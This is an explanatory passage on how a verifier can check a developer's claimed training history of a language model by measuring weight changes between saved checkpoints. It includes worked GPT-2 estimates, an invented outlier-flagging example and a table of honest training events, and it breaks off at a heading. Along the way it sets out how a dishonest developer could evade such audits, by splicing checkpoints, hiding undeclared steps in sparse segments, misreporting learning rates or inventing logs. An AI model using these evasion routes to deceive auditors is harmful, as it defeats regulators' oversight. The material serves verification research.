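# Checking a language model's claimed training history from the weight changes between its checkpoints

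## The claim, the checkpoints and the verifier's task

A language model consists of numbers called weights, and training sets their values through a long series of small adjustments. The finished weights do not directly show which texts shaped them, how much computation went into them, or whether training began from scratch. Regulators, customers and rival states may all want to know these things, but they mostly have to rely on what the developer tells them. One way to check the developer's claims is to use checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers routinely save during training.

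Suppose a developer submits 19 checkpoints and a dataset of web text, and claims that a single run on that dataset produced all 19, in the order given. The numbers come from an experiment by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which makes 19 with the starting weights. They call the developer the Prover and the party that tests the claim the Verifier. The Verifier might be a regulator, a foreign government, or a client who paid for the training.

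### From gradient steps to a training transcript

Training usually starts from random weights. At each step the program takes a batch of training data, in the GPT-2 run 491,520 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and computes the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the text in the batch. It then computes the gradient, the direction in which a change of the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves all the weights a little in the opposite direction. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, give the simplest form of this gradient step:

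$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta \, \nabla \hat{\mathcal{L}}(w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights after step $t$, $\hat{\mathcal{L}}$ for the average loss over the batch, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move for a given gradient.

The learning rate changes on a schedule during the run. In the GPT-2 experiment, it rose linearly to 0.0006 over the first 2,000 steps (the warm-up), then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of that by the end (the decay). So even in an honest run, the weights may move farther between some checkpoints than between others.

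Training for large models also rarely uses the bare formula. The optimizer is the part of the program that turns a gradient into a step. Common optimizers such as Adam and AdamW keep two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and use both to compute the next step. Two copies of a model with identical weights but different averages will therefore take different steps on the same batch, which is why *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) counts the optimizer's stored state as part of a checkpoint. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also requires a checkpoint to hold the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator, and the place that training had reached in the data. A Verifier needs all this to resume training from a checkpoint, but not to measure the distance between two checkpoints.

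A segment is the stretch of training between two successive checkpoints. The GPT-2 run has 18 segments of 1,000 steps, each covering about 490 million tokens. The training transcript is everything the Prover hands over, which Choi and colleagues write as $T = \{D, M, \mathcal{W}\}$: the data $D$ in order, the settings $M$ (the model's architecture, the optimizer, the loss function, the random seeds, perhaps the hardware), and the checkpoints $\mathcal{W} = (W_0, W_1, \dots, W_{18})$. The Prover writes the transcript and can do so after training, so it is not a neutral record.

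The GPT-2 run was pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. Commercial models then go through post-training. They are trained further on sample instructions and answers, often followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and the program adjusts the weights according to a score. A complete history has to cover both pretraining and post-training. The protocol of Choi and colleagues does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates the data during the run and the Prover cannot fix their order in advance.

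### Who would submit a false history

A developer may have trained on forbidden material, such as code for cyberattacks, and submit a clean dataset instead so that nobody looks for the corresponding skill. Choi and colleagues list this motive first in their table of reasons to lie. The same entry covers a model that has secretly learned to handle images although its declared data are all text.

Rules that apply only above a certain amount of computation give developers a reason to understate how much they used. Under the treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), an international authority would monitor training runs above one threshold and prohibit post-training runs above another, set at $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP). By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the GPT-2 run took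 about $6.6 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, about fifteen thousand times less than the post-training threshold. Declared and actual computation can also differ without dishonesty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at $10^{25}$ FLOP for which the chips performed $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ because they recomputed intermediate results to save memory.

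The Prover can also misreport the starting weights. A Prover who starts from somebody else's trained weights and calls them a fresh start saves the cost of the earlier training and hides the data that went into it. Shavit describes a variant in which the Prover reports one long run of its own as several short ones, each supposedly "initialized" where the last one stopped.

Other false histories include training that never took place. Safety training costs money, so a developer may skip some or all of it and claim to have done it all. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) notes that a trainer can advertise "a safety and fairness property that the model does not attain". A paid training provider has a similar incentive. In the setting of Xia and colleagues, the provider might skip updates, shrink the batches or substitute a cheaper base model, and still deliver a plausible-looking loss curve.

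Training on data beyond what is claimed for a segment is called data addition, and leaving out data that the transcript lists is called data subtraction. A Prover can combine the two by adding forbidden text to a segment and dropping an equal amount of the declared text, so that the number of training examples still matches the claim.

How good the Verifier's tests must be depends on what kind of adversary the Prover is. Shavit and Choi et al. both assume what cryptographers call a covert adversary, which would gain by breaking the rule but will do so only if it expects to keep looking compliant. The Verifier does not need certainty in each case to deter such a party. A substantial risk of exposure is enough, as long as the Prover would lose more from exposure than it would gain from the lie. A government that has already decided to leave an agreement is not a covert adversary, so this argument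 has little bearing on it. Shavit notes that the Verifier has an advantage because the Prover must commit to a transcript without knowing which tests will follow, and the Verifier can keep some of them secret, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does not disclose all its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

However, the covert adversary may be rich. Shavit allows for a Prover who would pay double the cost of a forbidden training run to get it past inspection, so a test that only makes forgery expensive may not deter such a Prover.

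### Faithfulness and uniqueness

The Verifier in the example has two things to find out, and evidence on one can be worthless for the other.

Choi and colleagues require that the Verifier be able to detect when the reported checkpoints could not have resulted from training on the reported data with the reported settings. They call this condition faithfulness. For example, the Prover might train on the declared dataset as far as checkpoint 9, then complete the list with later checkpoints from another run that had used undisclosed data earlier on. Every checkpoint in the list would be a genuine, working model, but 1,000 steps of training on the declared data would not lead from the last checkpoint of the first run to the first one taken from the second. The distances between checkpoints can reveal this kind of splice, because 19 checkpoints yield 18 weight changes $\|W_i - W_{i-1}\|_2$, and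 the one across the splice will tend to be too large.

The uniqueness condition requires that, after a real run on data $D^*$, the Prover cannot find a different dataset $D$ that would honestly lead to the same final weights through a valid series of checkpoints. The crudest violation is to claim that the final weights were the random starting point, which leaves no training steps for the Verifier to contradict. A more laborious one is to add carefully chosen noise to innocent examples until their gradient steps lead to the weights the Prover wants. If a Verifier reruns a segment of this transcript, the result will agree with the reported checkpoint because the steps really do have that effect, and the transcript is false only about where the weights first came from.

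Well-behaved weight changes therefore provide evidence about faithfulness but almost none about uniqueness. For uniqueness, the Verifier has to restrict in advance which starting weights and data order the Prover may use.

Choi and colleagues' full requirement is that the Verifier's procedure must accept an honest transcript with probability at least $1-\delta_1$ and must reject, with probability at least $1-\delta_2$, any transcript an adversary could feasibly compute that contains a false dataset. Both $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ should be far below one half. They offer heuristic tests, which they do not claim meet this standard. They also concede that any test that uses much less computation than training will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few examples, so their tests target false claims about a substantial fraction of the data.

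### Why the Verifier does not repeat the run

One way to check the claim is to rerun the whole training from $W_0$ and see whether it ends at $W_{18}$. This is affordable for a GPT-2-sized model but not as a general policy. Choi and colleagues observe that a government that did it for every model would need to spend as much on computing as all the developers together. The expense matters even if the Prover pays, since Shavit expects developers to accept an overhead of 1% far more readily than one of 20%.

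The two runs would also end with different weights. Chips round their results, and different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order, which creates tiny discrepancies at each step that carry forward into later steps. In *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), Jia and colleagues note that the same starting weights and the same order of batches can lead to vastly different final weights on different graphics processors. A Verifier who found a mismatch at step 18,000 would not know whether a false claim by the Prover or rounding had caused it. But according to Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues in *SciCheck* (2026), a few optimizer steps from a known state and known batches can be reproduced up to small rounding differences. A Verifier can therefore check a run piece by piece even when nobody can check it end to end.

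In 2026, Xia and colleagues eliminated hardware noise by forcing the calculations into a fixed order, and reproduced 2,100 training steps bit for bit on models of 7 to 14 billion weights. They did this for LoRA fine-tuning, a form of post-training that adjusts a small set of added weights while the original ones stay fixed, and not for pretraining across thousands of chips. Hardware noise therefore looks avoidable in principle, but a Verifier cannot assume that the Prover's run avoided it.

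Even if retraining reproduced every checkpoint exactly, it would not show that the claimed transcript is the only one that could have produced them, because a well-made false transcript also repeats correctly. A Prover may also refuse to hand over its data and weights. The Verifier can instead take measurements that need little compute on every segment, including weight change, and retrain only the few segments that look wrong.

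### The line of work since 2021

The idea began as a way to settle disputes over stolen models. Jia and colleagues reasoned in 2021 that only the party who had really trained a model would have its intermediate checkpoints, and they counted a forgery as successful only if it cost less than honest training. Other researchers soon found such forgeries. In 2023 Shavit considered a Prover who did train the model and knows its true history, but wants to conceal it, possibly at great expense. He named the task of exposing such a Prover Proof-of-Training-Transcript and left it unsolved. Later that year, Choi and colleagues published tests for a narrower version that concerns only the data. Interest revived in 2025, partly because of work on arms control: *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes it a goal of verification to confirm that models were trained as their developers declare.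 Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *PoTS*, judged retraining whole segments too expensive for large language models and proposed checking single steps, on a few layers of the model, during training. Several 2026 systems returned to repeating selected stretches of training from committed states, among them *OVIG* (2026), *ReplayAudit*, *SciCheck* (on networks of at most 500,000 weights) and the method of Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, which they ran on language models of 100 million to 2 billion weights. Liu and Sharma criticize the statistical tests of 2023 for low detection rates when a Prover adds undeclared data. The criticism applies to the tests that look for traces of the declared data in a checkpoint, which Choi and colleagues themselves say cannot reveal additions. It applies less to their tests of weight changes, which they introduced partly to detect additions.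 The newer systems require the Prover to record or commit to the run as it happens, and a survey of April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), still rates transcript checks as a method that "requires R&D". A Verifier who receives 19 finished checkpoints and a dataset, with no such records, has to rely largely on the tests of 2021 and 2023.

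## Measuring the weight change between checkpoints

One can treat the 124 million weights in a GPT-2 checkpoint as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The weight change of segment $i$ is the straight-line distance between the points at its two ends:

$$d_i = \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \left(w_{i,j} - w_{i-1,j}\right)^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $w_{i,j}$ is the value of weight $j$ in checkpoint $i$. The Verifier subtracts one checkpoint's weights from another's, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. This requires no training data or retraining. The distances of all segments, in order, make up the weight-change series. Choi and colleagues check whether each distance is similar to those of nearby segments. But the distances in an honest run can differ tenfold because of the training settings alone, so the Verifier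 should first work out what series to expect.

### How the distance grows with the number of steps

Suppose a segment consists of $k$ steps, and write $s_t$ for the movement of the weights at step $t$. The difference between the two checkpoints is the sum of these movements, and its squared length is

$$d_i^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \lVert s_t \rVert^2 + 2 \sum_{t < t'} \langle s_t, s_{t'} \rangle$$

The inner product $\langle s_t, s_{t'} \rangle$ is positive if two steps point in similar directions, zero if they are perpendicular and negative if they oppose each other. If every step has size $u$ and the steps point in unrelated directions, the second sum is roughly zero and the weight change is near $u\sqrt{k}$, as in a random walk. If they all point in the same direction, the weight change is $ku$. After 1,000 steps, the model is therefore about 32 step lengths from where it started in the first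 case and 1,000 in the second. Each gradient is noisy because it is computed from a small random sample of text, so real training is probably closer to the lower figure.

The distance can fall below the lower figure, $u\sqrt{k}$, when later steps undo part of what earlier ones did, because the second sum is then negative. Recent measurements suggest that this is normal. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, measured three weight matrices in one layer of OpenCoder-1.5B, a code model trained at a constant learning rate. Over 1,000 steps, the matrices moved 0.51 to 0.67 times as far as a random walk would have taken them. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the ratio was 0.65 early in training and 0.30 late in training, so the steps cancelled each other more late in the run.

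Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, found something similar in open models whose developers publish intermediate checkpoints. The distance grew as the number of steps raised to a power between 0.35 and 0.42, compared with 0.5 for a random walk. At a power of 0.4, quadrupling the length of a segment multiplies the distance by about 1.7, whereas a random walk would double it.

The cancelling also depends on the learning rate. In *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, Singh, He and colleagues (2024) saved an image classifier after every pass through its data and measured the angle between successive net movements. The angle exceeded 90 degrees soon after the start, so each movement partly reversed the one before it. After the scheduled drops in the learning rate, the angle fell below 90 degrees. They attribute this to large steps overshooting along directions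 in which the loss curves steeply, so that the next step moves back, while smaller steps overshoot less. The evidence covers only a handful of models, and Wilam's figures come from a single layer. Still, $u\sqrt{k}$ looks like a usable guess for segments of about 1,000 steps, and too high for much longer ones.

### A worked estimate for the GPT-2 run

Under Adam, each step moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. If the GPT-2 run used Adam or a close relative, a step at the peak learning rate of 0.0006 has the size

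$$u \approx 0.0006 \times \sqrt{124{,}000{,}000} \approx 6.7$$

The weight change over a segment of 1,000 such steps is then between about 211, if the steps point in unrelated directions, and about 6,700, if they all point in the same direction. These are rough estimates from the published settings, not measurements. They assume that the learning rate stays at its peak, that there is no weight decay, and that every weight moves by the full learning rate at every step.

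The last of these simplifications is wrong for a single step but does little harm over a segment. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, worked out the size of an AdamW step for the case in which the gradients are pure noise:

$$u = \eta \sqrt{N \, \frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}}$$

Here $\beta_1$ sets how slowly old gradients fade from Adam's running average. With the common value of 0.9, the step is only 0.23 times as large as the simple estimate, about 1.5 instead of 6.7. But the running average also spreads each gradient over many later steps, so neighbouring steps overlap and point in similar directions. Kosson and colleagues calculate that a gradient's contributions eventually add up to $\eta\sqrt{N}$, the same as in the simple estimate. Over 1,000 steps the two effects offset each other, so the estimate is still 211. If GPT-2's steps also cancelled one another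 as much as OpenCoder's, the actual weight change would be roughly 108 to 142.

Holding the learning rate at its peak matters far more. The estimates below follow the run's actual warm-up and decay.

| Segment | Steps | Sum of learning rates | Weight change if steps are unrelated | Weight change if steps all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1,000 | 0.15 | 61 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 1,000–2,000 | 0.45 | 161 | 5,000 |
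| 3 | 2,000–3,000 | 0.60 | 211 | 6,700 |
| 10 | 9,000–10,000 | 0.36 | 126 | 4,000 |
| 18 | 17,000–18,000 | 0.062 | 22 | 690 |

In an honestly reported run, the weight change per segment would more than triple over the first three segments and then fall by a factor of about ten. A weight change of 100 would be normal in the middle of the run but nearly five times too large in the last segment.

### Weight decay and batch size

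Weight decay is a setting that pulls every weight a little towards zero at each step, by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of its value, where $\lambda$ is the decay strength. Gradient noise makes the weights larger and decay makes them smaller, until the two balance. For AdamW at a constant learning rate, Kosson and colleagues put the norm of the weights at that point at

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{\eta N}{2\lambda}}$$

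They derive this for the weights of a single neuron, under the assumption that noise dominates. Applied to all of GPT-2 at the peak learning rate, with a decay strength of 0.1 (a common choice), it gives a norm of about 610. In the same random-walk model, two checkpoints $k$ steps apart then lie at a distance of

$$\sqrt{2}\,R\,\sqrt{1 - (1-\eta\lambda)^k}$$

For 1,000 steps this gives 208, so decay hardly changes the earlier estimate of 211. For 10,000 steps it gives 580, compared with 668 without decay. The distance never exceeds $\sqrt{2}\,R$, or about 860, however long the segment is. Two unrelated models with the same norm are also about 860 apart, so if the checkpoints are far enough apart in training, an honest segment can be as long as the jump at a splice. A real run would take a while to reach that distance, since the squared norm needs about 8,000 steps to close most of the gap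 to its final value, and the learning rate changes in the meantime.

A larger batch averages out some of the noise in the gradient, so successive steps point in more similar directions. Under Adam, each step stays about the same size, $u$, and the weight change over $k$ steps rises from $u\sqrt{k}$ towards $ku$.

The batch size also determines how many steps it takes to train on a given amount of text. According to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), one step covers 2.1 million tokens in Pythia and 4.2 million in OLMo 2, two families of open models. In the GPT-2 run, it covers about half a million. A billion tokens therefore takes about 2,000 steps in the GPT-2 run, fewer than 500 in Pythia and about 240 in OLMo 2. A Verifier who compares weight changes per billion tokens across these runs will find large differences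 caused only by the batch size.

The batch size can also change during a run. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) proposes enlarging the batch as the weights move away from their starting point, because gradient noise grows with that distance. If the developer saves checkpoints at fixed token intervals, later segments will then contain fewer steps, which alone may make their weight changes smaller.

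### What the optimizer hides

In the plain gradient step that Jia and colleagues describe, the weights move by the learning rate times the gradient. Text that the model predicts badly tends to produce large gradients, so a batch of such text moves the weights farther. Adam removes most of this effect by dividing each weight's averaged gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. The step size still depends somewhat on how consistent the gradients are. With $\beta_1$ at 0.9, it ranges from $0.23\,\eta\sqrt{N}$ when the gradients are pure noise to $\eta\sqrt{N}$ when they agree completely, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $N$ is the number of weights.

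Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, removes even that. Finlayson (2026), in *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*, gives its update for a gradient matrix $G$ as

$$\Delta W \approx G\,(G^\top G)^{-1/2}$$

This keeps the directions of the gradient but sets all its singular values to one. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its main directions. For a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the step then has size $\eta\sqrt{\min(m,n)}$, or a fixed multiple of this that depends on the software. Large or consistent gradients can't make the step larger.

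Under these optimizers, the weight-change series contains much more information about how many steps the Prover took, and how closely their directions matched, than about the data. Running a segment for 50% more steps than declared would increase the size of its weight change by about 22% if the steps' directions are unrelated and by 50% if they are the same. Replacing half of the declared text, with the number of steps unchanged, would change the size only if the new text made the steps' directions more or less similar.

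The Verifier also needs to know which optimizer the Prover used to calculate an expected distance from the learning rate. In April 2026, Finlayson listed inferring the optimizer from finished weights as "not yet researched", although he suggested that unusually even singular values might indicate Muon. For now, the Verifier has to take the optimizer from the transcript.

### Relative, per-layer and rate-adjusted changes

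Dividing the weight change by the norm of the earlier checkpoint, $d_i / \lVert W_{i-1} \rVert_2$, gives a relative change that can be compared across model sizes and training stages. Shiromani calculated this for released checkpoints. Two long stretches at the end of Olmo 3's pretraining moved the weights by about 0.37 of their norm, and supervised fine-tuning on sample answers moved them by about 0.15. Reinforcement learning that started directly from the pretrained model moved them by only 0.0006 to 0.0015. The reinforcement-learning stage needs its own plot scale because the whole stage would be invisible on a plot scaled for pretraining.

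A small weight change can have a large effect on a model's behaviour, so the size of the change is a poor guide to its effect. Shiromani compared each change with random changes of the same size by measuring how far each shifted the model's predictions. The reinforcement-learning changes shifted them roughly 400 to 1,500 times as much as random ones, while the pretraining changes shifted them about as much as random ones on ordinary prose.

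A drawback of the relative change is that its denominator, the weight norm, also changes during training. The norms of the three OpenCoder matrices grew by 81% to 89% between the first and last checkpoints that Wilam examined. With that much growth, the relative change would fall by almost half even if the absolute change stayed the same.

Another option is to compute the weight change for each layer or weight matrix separately. The squared changes of the parts add up to the squared change of the whole, so the largest matrices dominate the total and can drown out a jump in a small one. The parts also behave differently in honest training:

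- In the pretraining runs behind *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, the output head, which turns the model's internal state into predictions for the next token, changed more than any other group of weights.
- In small Pythia models, Singh and colleagues found that the attention weights of the middle layers settled later than those of the early and late layers. The difference faded in models with a billion weights or more.
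- *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reports on post-training with evolution strategies, a method that tries out random changes to the weights. The large matrices followed the random-walk law throughout, while the scaling factors in the normalization layers moved quickly at first and then stopped.

A Verifier should compare a matrix with the same matrix at earlier checkpoints or in another run before comparing it with neighbouring matrices.

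To remove the effect of the schedule, the Verifier can divide each weight change by the sum of the learning rates over its segment. The five random-walk estimates in the GPT-2 table, which range from 22 to 211, then become 407, 359, 352, 352 and 352. This series is flat apart from the warm-up, so a departure from the schedule would be much easier to see. Dividing the result by $\sqrt{N}$ gives a rough measure of how well the steps agree under Adam, which is 1 if they all point the same way and about 0.03 for 1,000 unrelated steps of equal size.

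This adjustment works best for segments with the same number of steps. If the numbers differ, the square root of the summed squared learning rates is a better divisor, because a random walk grows in proportion to it. Both versions rely on learning rates reported by the Prover. Choi and colleagues point out that a Prover might shrink a large change by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it reports, and they leave open whether this would harm the model.

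### Distance, path length and checkpoint spacing

The weight change is the distance between the two ends of a segment, while the weights may have taken a much longer route between them. By the triangle inequality,

$$d_i \le \sum_{t=1}^{k} \lVert s_t \rVert$$

so the distance is only a lower bound on the path. In the GPT-2 estimate, 1,000 noisy steps of size 1.5 add up to a path of about 1,500, but they end only about 211 from the start. At a constant learning rate, no more than a seventh of the movement shows up in the measurement.

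A Prover could train on undeclared data in the middle of a segment and then bring the weights back. If the weights return exactly to where they were, the undeclared training affects neither the checkpoints nor the model, although it does use computation that the Prover may have had to declare. It is more worrying if the weights return almost all the way. Shiromani's figures for post-training suggest that a remaining difference of a thousandth of the weight norm is enough to change behaviour noticeably, and the Verifier would not notice a difference of that size in a pretraining segment.

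Undeclared training is even easier to hide when checkpoints are far apart. Suppose all training steps are equal in size and point in unrelated directions. If a Prover adds 1,000 undeclared steps to a segment of 1,000, the weight change grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 41%. If the Prover adds them to a segment of 40,000 steps, the weight change grows by only about 1.2%, which would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

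Developers of open models differ widely in how often they publish checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) surveys several of these models. Pythia has 154 checkpoints per model: one at the start, ten at doubling intervals up to step 512, and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. SmolLM3 has one every 40,000 steps, or about 94 billion tokens. Olmo 3 has none between the start and step 1,000 of its first stage, so nobody can use the public files to follow the weights through that period. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) counts 267 checkpoints for the smallest OLMo 2 model, saved at least every 1,000 steps.

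Uneven spacing between checkpoints itself creates patterns in the weight changes. Pythia's first segments are 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps long, and the lengths keep doubling up to 256. The weight change per segment would therefore rise steeply even if every step were the same size, and the learning-rate warm-up makes the rise steeper. The Verifier can skip checkpoints to make the spacing more even, but cannot recover checkpoints that the Prover never saved.

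Once the checkpoints are available, measuring more than the distances between neighbours takes little extra work. Singh and colleagues compare every checkpoint with every other one, and track the distance from the start and the angle between successive movements. In their comparison of 39 checkpoints per Pythia model, the warm-up appears as a separate block. The distances between neighbours don't show direction, so angles are needed to tell whether two movements of 200 left the model 400 from where it began, back at the same point, or somewhere in between.

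### Traps in the files

Some oddities in a series come from how a developer stores the weights. Many developers save them in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can shift each weight by up to about 0.4% of its value. This shift is negligible next to a pretraining segment that moves the weights by a tenth of their norm, but larger than the whole movement in many post-training stages. Even then, rounding may have little effect on the norm of the weight change. Shiromani repeated the preference training of a small OLMo 2 model, a stage in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The norm of the weight change was within 1% of that in the released bfloat16 files, even though rounding had left 48% of the released weights unchanged. Counting the changed weights would have been far less reliable than measuring the distance. The Verifier should in any case do the subtraction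 and the sum in higher precision.

Training in bfloat16 affects the weight change more than storing checkpoints in it does. Training runs normally keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights so that small updates can accumulate. Without one, an update smaller than half the gap to the next representable number is lost. In Shiromani's fine-tuning runs, this froze between 36% and 99% of the weights, depending on the learning rate. At the two lower learning rates, the weights moved 1.5 to 14 times farther with a master copy than without one on the same recipe. The same work gives a rule of thumb that a weight doesn't change if its magnitude is more than about 256 to 512 times the learning rate. At the end of the GPT-2 schedule, that would be any weight above roughly 0.015 to 0.03, so without a master copy the change between checkpoints would decline much more steeply than the schedule predicts.

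An embedding matrix holds one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Some models, including GPT-2, use the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them. GPT-2's total of 124 million weights counts this matrix once. If a file stores two copies of a shared matrix, the Verifier has to drop one to avoid counting its change twice in the squared distance. Pythia has two separate matrices, so both belong in the sum. If the developer adds tokens to the vocabulary partway through training, the matrices before and after have different shapes and cannot be subtracted. The Verifier can compare the rows for tokens in both versions and report the new rows separately.

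Software that converts checkpoints to another format can also rearrange their contents. Choi and colleagues note that one can reorder a layer's hidden units without changing what the model computes. Two files can therefore contain the same model even though their weights are far apart, so the Verifier should confirm that all checkpoints use the same layout before interpreting a large weight change.

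Developers sometimes save an average of recent weights because it often performs better. If each saved checkpoint is the mean of the last four raw ones, the difference between two neighbouring averages is a quarter of the net weight change over four segments. In a random walk, this averaging halves the measured weight changes and spreads a single jump over four segments. A jump three times the usual size would then appear only about 1.7 times the usual size. A Verifier who wants to rerun a segment also needs the raw weights, because training continued from those rather than from the averages.

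The order of the checkpoint files may not be the order of training. At 1.57 trillion tokens, OpenCoder's developers started a branch with a falling learning rate and ran it to 1.67 trillion, while the main run continued to 2.03 trillion. Sorting the checkpoints by token count would mix the two runs, and the weights would appear to jump back and forth between them even if the Prover had reported the training honestly. The Verifier should ask the Prover for each checkpoint's parent as well as its step number, and measure each weight change from the parent.

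## Telling a suspicious change from an ordinary training event

Once the Verifier has measured the weight change between each checkpoint and its parent, it has to decide which segments need a closer look. Choi and colleagues tell the Verifier to retrain a segment if its weight change is unlike those of nearby segments, but they leave the threshold to future work, noting only that it should depend on how much retraining the Verifier can do. The procedure below uses standard outlier statistics to set the threshold. A Verifier should try it on honest runs before relying on it, because real weight changes may scatter more widely than the statistics assume.

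### A flagging procedure

1. Divide each weight change $d_i$ by $q_i = \sqrt{\sum_t \eta_t^2}$, where the sum runs over the learning rates $\eta_t$ of all steps in the segment. This removes the effect of the schedule.
2. Take the logarithm, $x_i = \ln(d_i/q_i)$, so that a doubling and a halving count as equally large.
3. Subtract the median of the neighbouring segments, for example the two before and the two after (at the ends of the series, the nearest four). Call the result $r_i$.
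4. Divide by the typical size of these differences across the whole training stage:

$$z_i = \frac{r_i}{1.4826 \times \operatorname{median}_j |r_j|}$$

The Verifier flags the segment if $|z_i|$ exceeds a chosen limit. The median in the denominator is the median absolute deviation. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it equal to the standard deviation when the values are normally distributed.

The series below is invented. It has 12 segments of 1,000 steps each, and the declared learning rate halves after segment 8. Because the segments are equally long and the declared rate is constant within each one, dividing by the rate has the same effect as dividing by $q_i$.

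| Segment | Declared rate (× 0.0001) | Weight change | Weight change ÷ rate | Score $z_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 204 | 34.0 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 6 | 199 | 33.2 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 6 | 201 | 33.5 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 6 | 196 | 32.7 | −0.7 |
| 5 | 6 | 243 | 40.5 | **7.1** |
| 6 | 6 | 198 | 33.0 | −0.3 |
| 7 | 6 | 203 | 33.8 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 6 | 114 | 19.0 | **−20.0** |
| 9 | 3 | 99 | 33.0 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 3 | 97 | 32.3 | −0.6 |
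| 11 | 3 | 100 | 33.3 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 3 | 98 | 32.7 | 0.0 |

In segment 5, the Prover secretly trained for 50% more steps than it declared. In segment 8, the training program crashed and restarted, then raised the learning rate from zero back to its normal level over the full 1,000 steps. The declared schedule doesn't include this. The restart in segment 8 is harmless but has by far the larger score, so the Verifier can use the score only to choose which segments to investigate.

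An entry in the training log accounts for the small weight change in segment 8. If the learning rate rises linearly from zero over a segment, a random walk covers $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 58%, of its usual distance. The measured change is 57% of the roughly 200 in the segments just before it, which have the same declared rate. When the Verifier recalculates the score with the logged rates, it shrinks to −0.1. The log has no such entry to account for segment 5, so the Verifier would retrain that segment.

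Without the adjustment, the Verifier would have missed the dip, because the raw sequence 203, 114, 99 looks like an ordinary decline around the time the rate halves. The median also matters, because with an ordinary standard deviation in the denominator, segment 8 would have inflated the scale about sixfold and segment 5 would have scored below 2.

Comparing a segment with its neighbours is fair only if they all belong to the same training stage. The method also misses anything that affects all segments equally. If the Prover adds data throughout the run, the weight changes are larger in every segment and none stands out. Choi and colleagues therefore have the Verifier retrain some randomly chosen segments as well, to learn how large the weight changes from the declared training should be.

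### Choosing the limit

Suppose a run has 150 segments, about as many as the public Pythia runs. If the Verifier accepts a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per segment, it should expect 0.15 false flags in an honest run, with about a 14% chance of at least one. At a rate of 5%, it should expect 7.5, and the chance of at least one is over 99.9%. If the scatter follows a bell curve, these rates correspond to score limits of about 3.3 and 2.0.

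If the segments are equally long, the Verifier should expect retraining innocent segments to take a share of the original computation equal to the false-alarm rate. This is 5% at the looser limit and 0.1% at the stricter one.

The stricter limit of 3.3 misses more undeclared training than a limit of 2.0. Given the scatter in the invented series, a segment has to move about 10% farther than its neighbours to score 3.3, and about 6% farther to score 2.0. If the weights follow a random walk, a Prover could produce these increases by running about 20% and 11% more steps than declared. The corresponding limit would still miss additions of these sizes about half the time, because chance variation can push the score to either side of it.

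Both false-alarm rates are underestimates if honest runs produce more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, which seems likely given the events described below. The Verifier can check this by running the procedure on open models with published checkpoints and counting the flags. A limit that produces ten flags in an honest run of 150 segments has a false-alarm rate of about 7%, even if the formula gives a lower rate.

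### What honest events look like

| Event | Effect on the weight-change series | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate change | A rise or fall roughly in proportion to the rate, which disappears after adjustment | The rate logged at each step |
| Restart without optimizer state | Often almost nothing; a dip if the rate warms up again | The launch log and the optimizer file from which the program resumed |
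| Rollback after a loss spike | Nothing on the surviving branch; a jump if a discarded checkpoint remains in the list | The parent of each checkpoint; step numbers that occur twice in the log |
| Batch-size increase | Some rise for the same number of steps; usually a fall for the same number of tokens | Tokens per step in the log |
| New data mixture | Often little under Adam | The data loader's settings and token counts by source |
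| Context extension | A new level if the stage has its own learning rate and batch size | Sequence length and position settings in the model's configuration file |
| Weight averaging | Smaller, smoother changes, or a single jump where the developer merged several models | The raw checkpoints, from which the Verifier can recompute the average |
| New post-training stage | Usually a sharp drop, sometimes to a few thousandths of the pretraining level | The stage's configuration and the hash of its starting checkpoint |

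The Prover supplies most of these records, and a Prover willing to invent checkpoints may also invent log entries. An explanation should therefore count only if it predicts the direction and approximate size of the anomaly, as the warm-up did in segment 8. A log entry recording a warm-up would not have explained segment 5, because a warm-up makes the weight change smaller. Logs that an outside service recorded during training are better evidence than a history written afterwards. Even honest histories contain mistakes, as the open runs below show.

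### Learning rates and batches in Marin 8B

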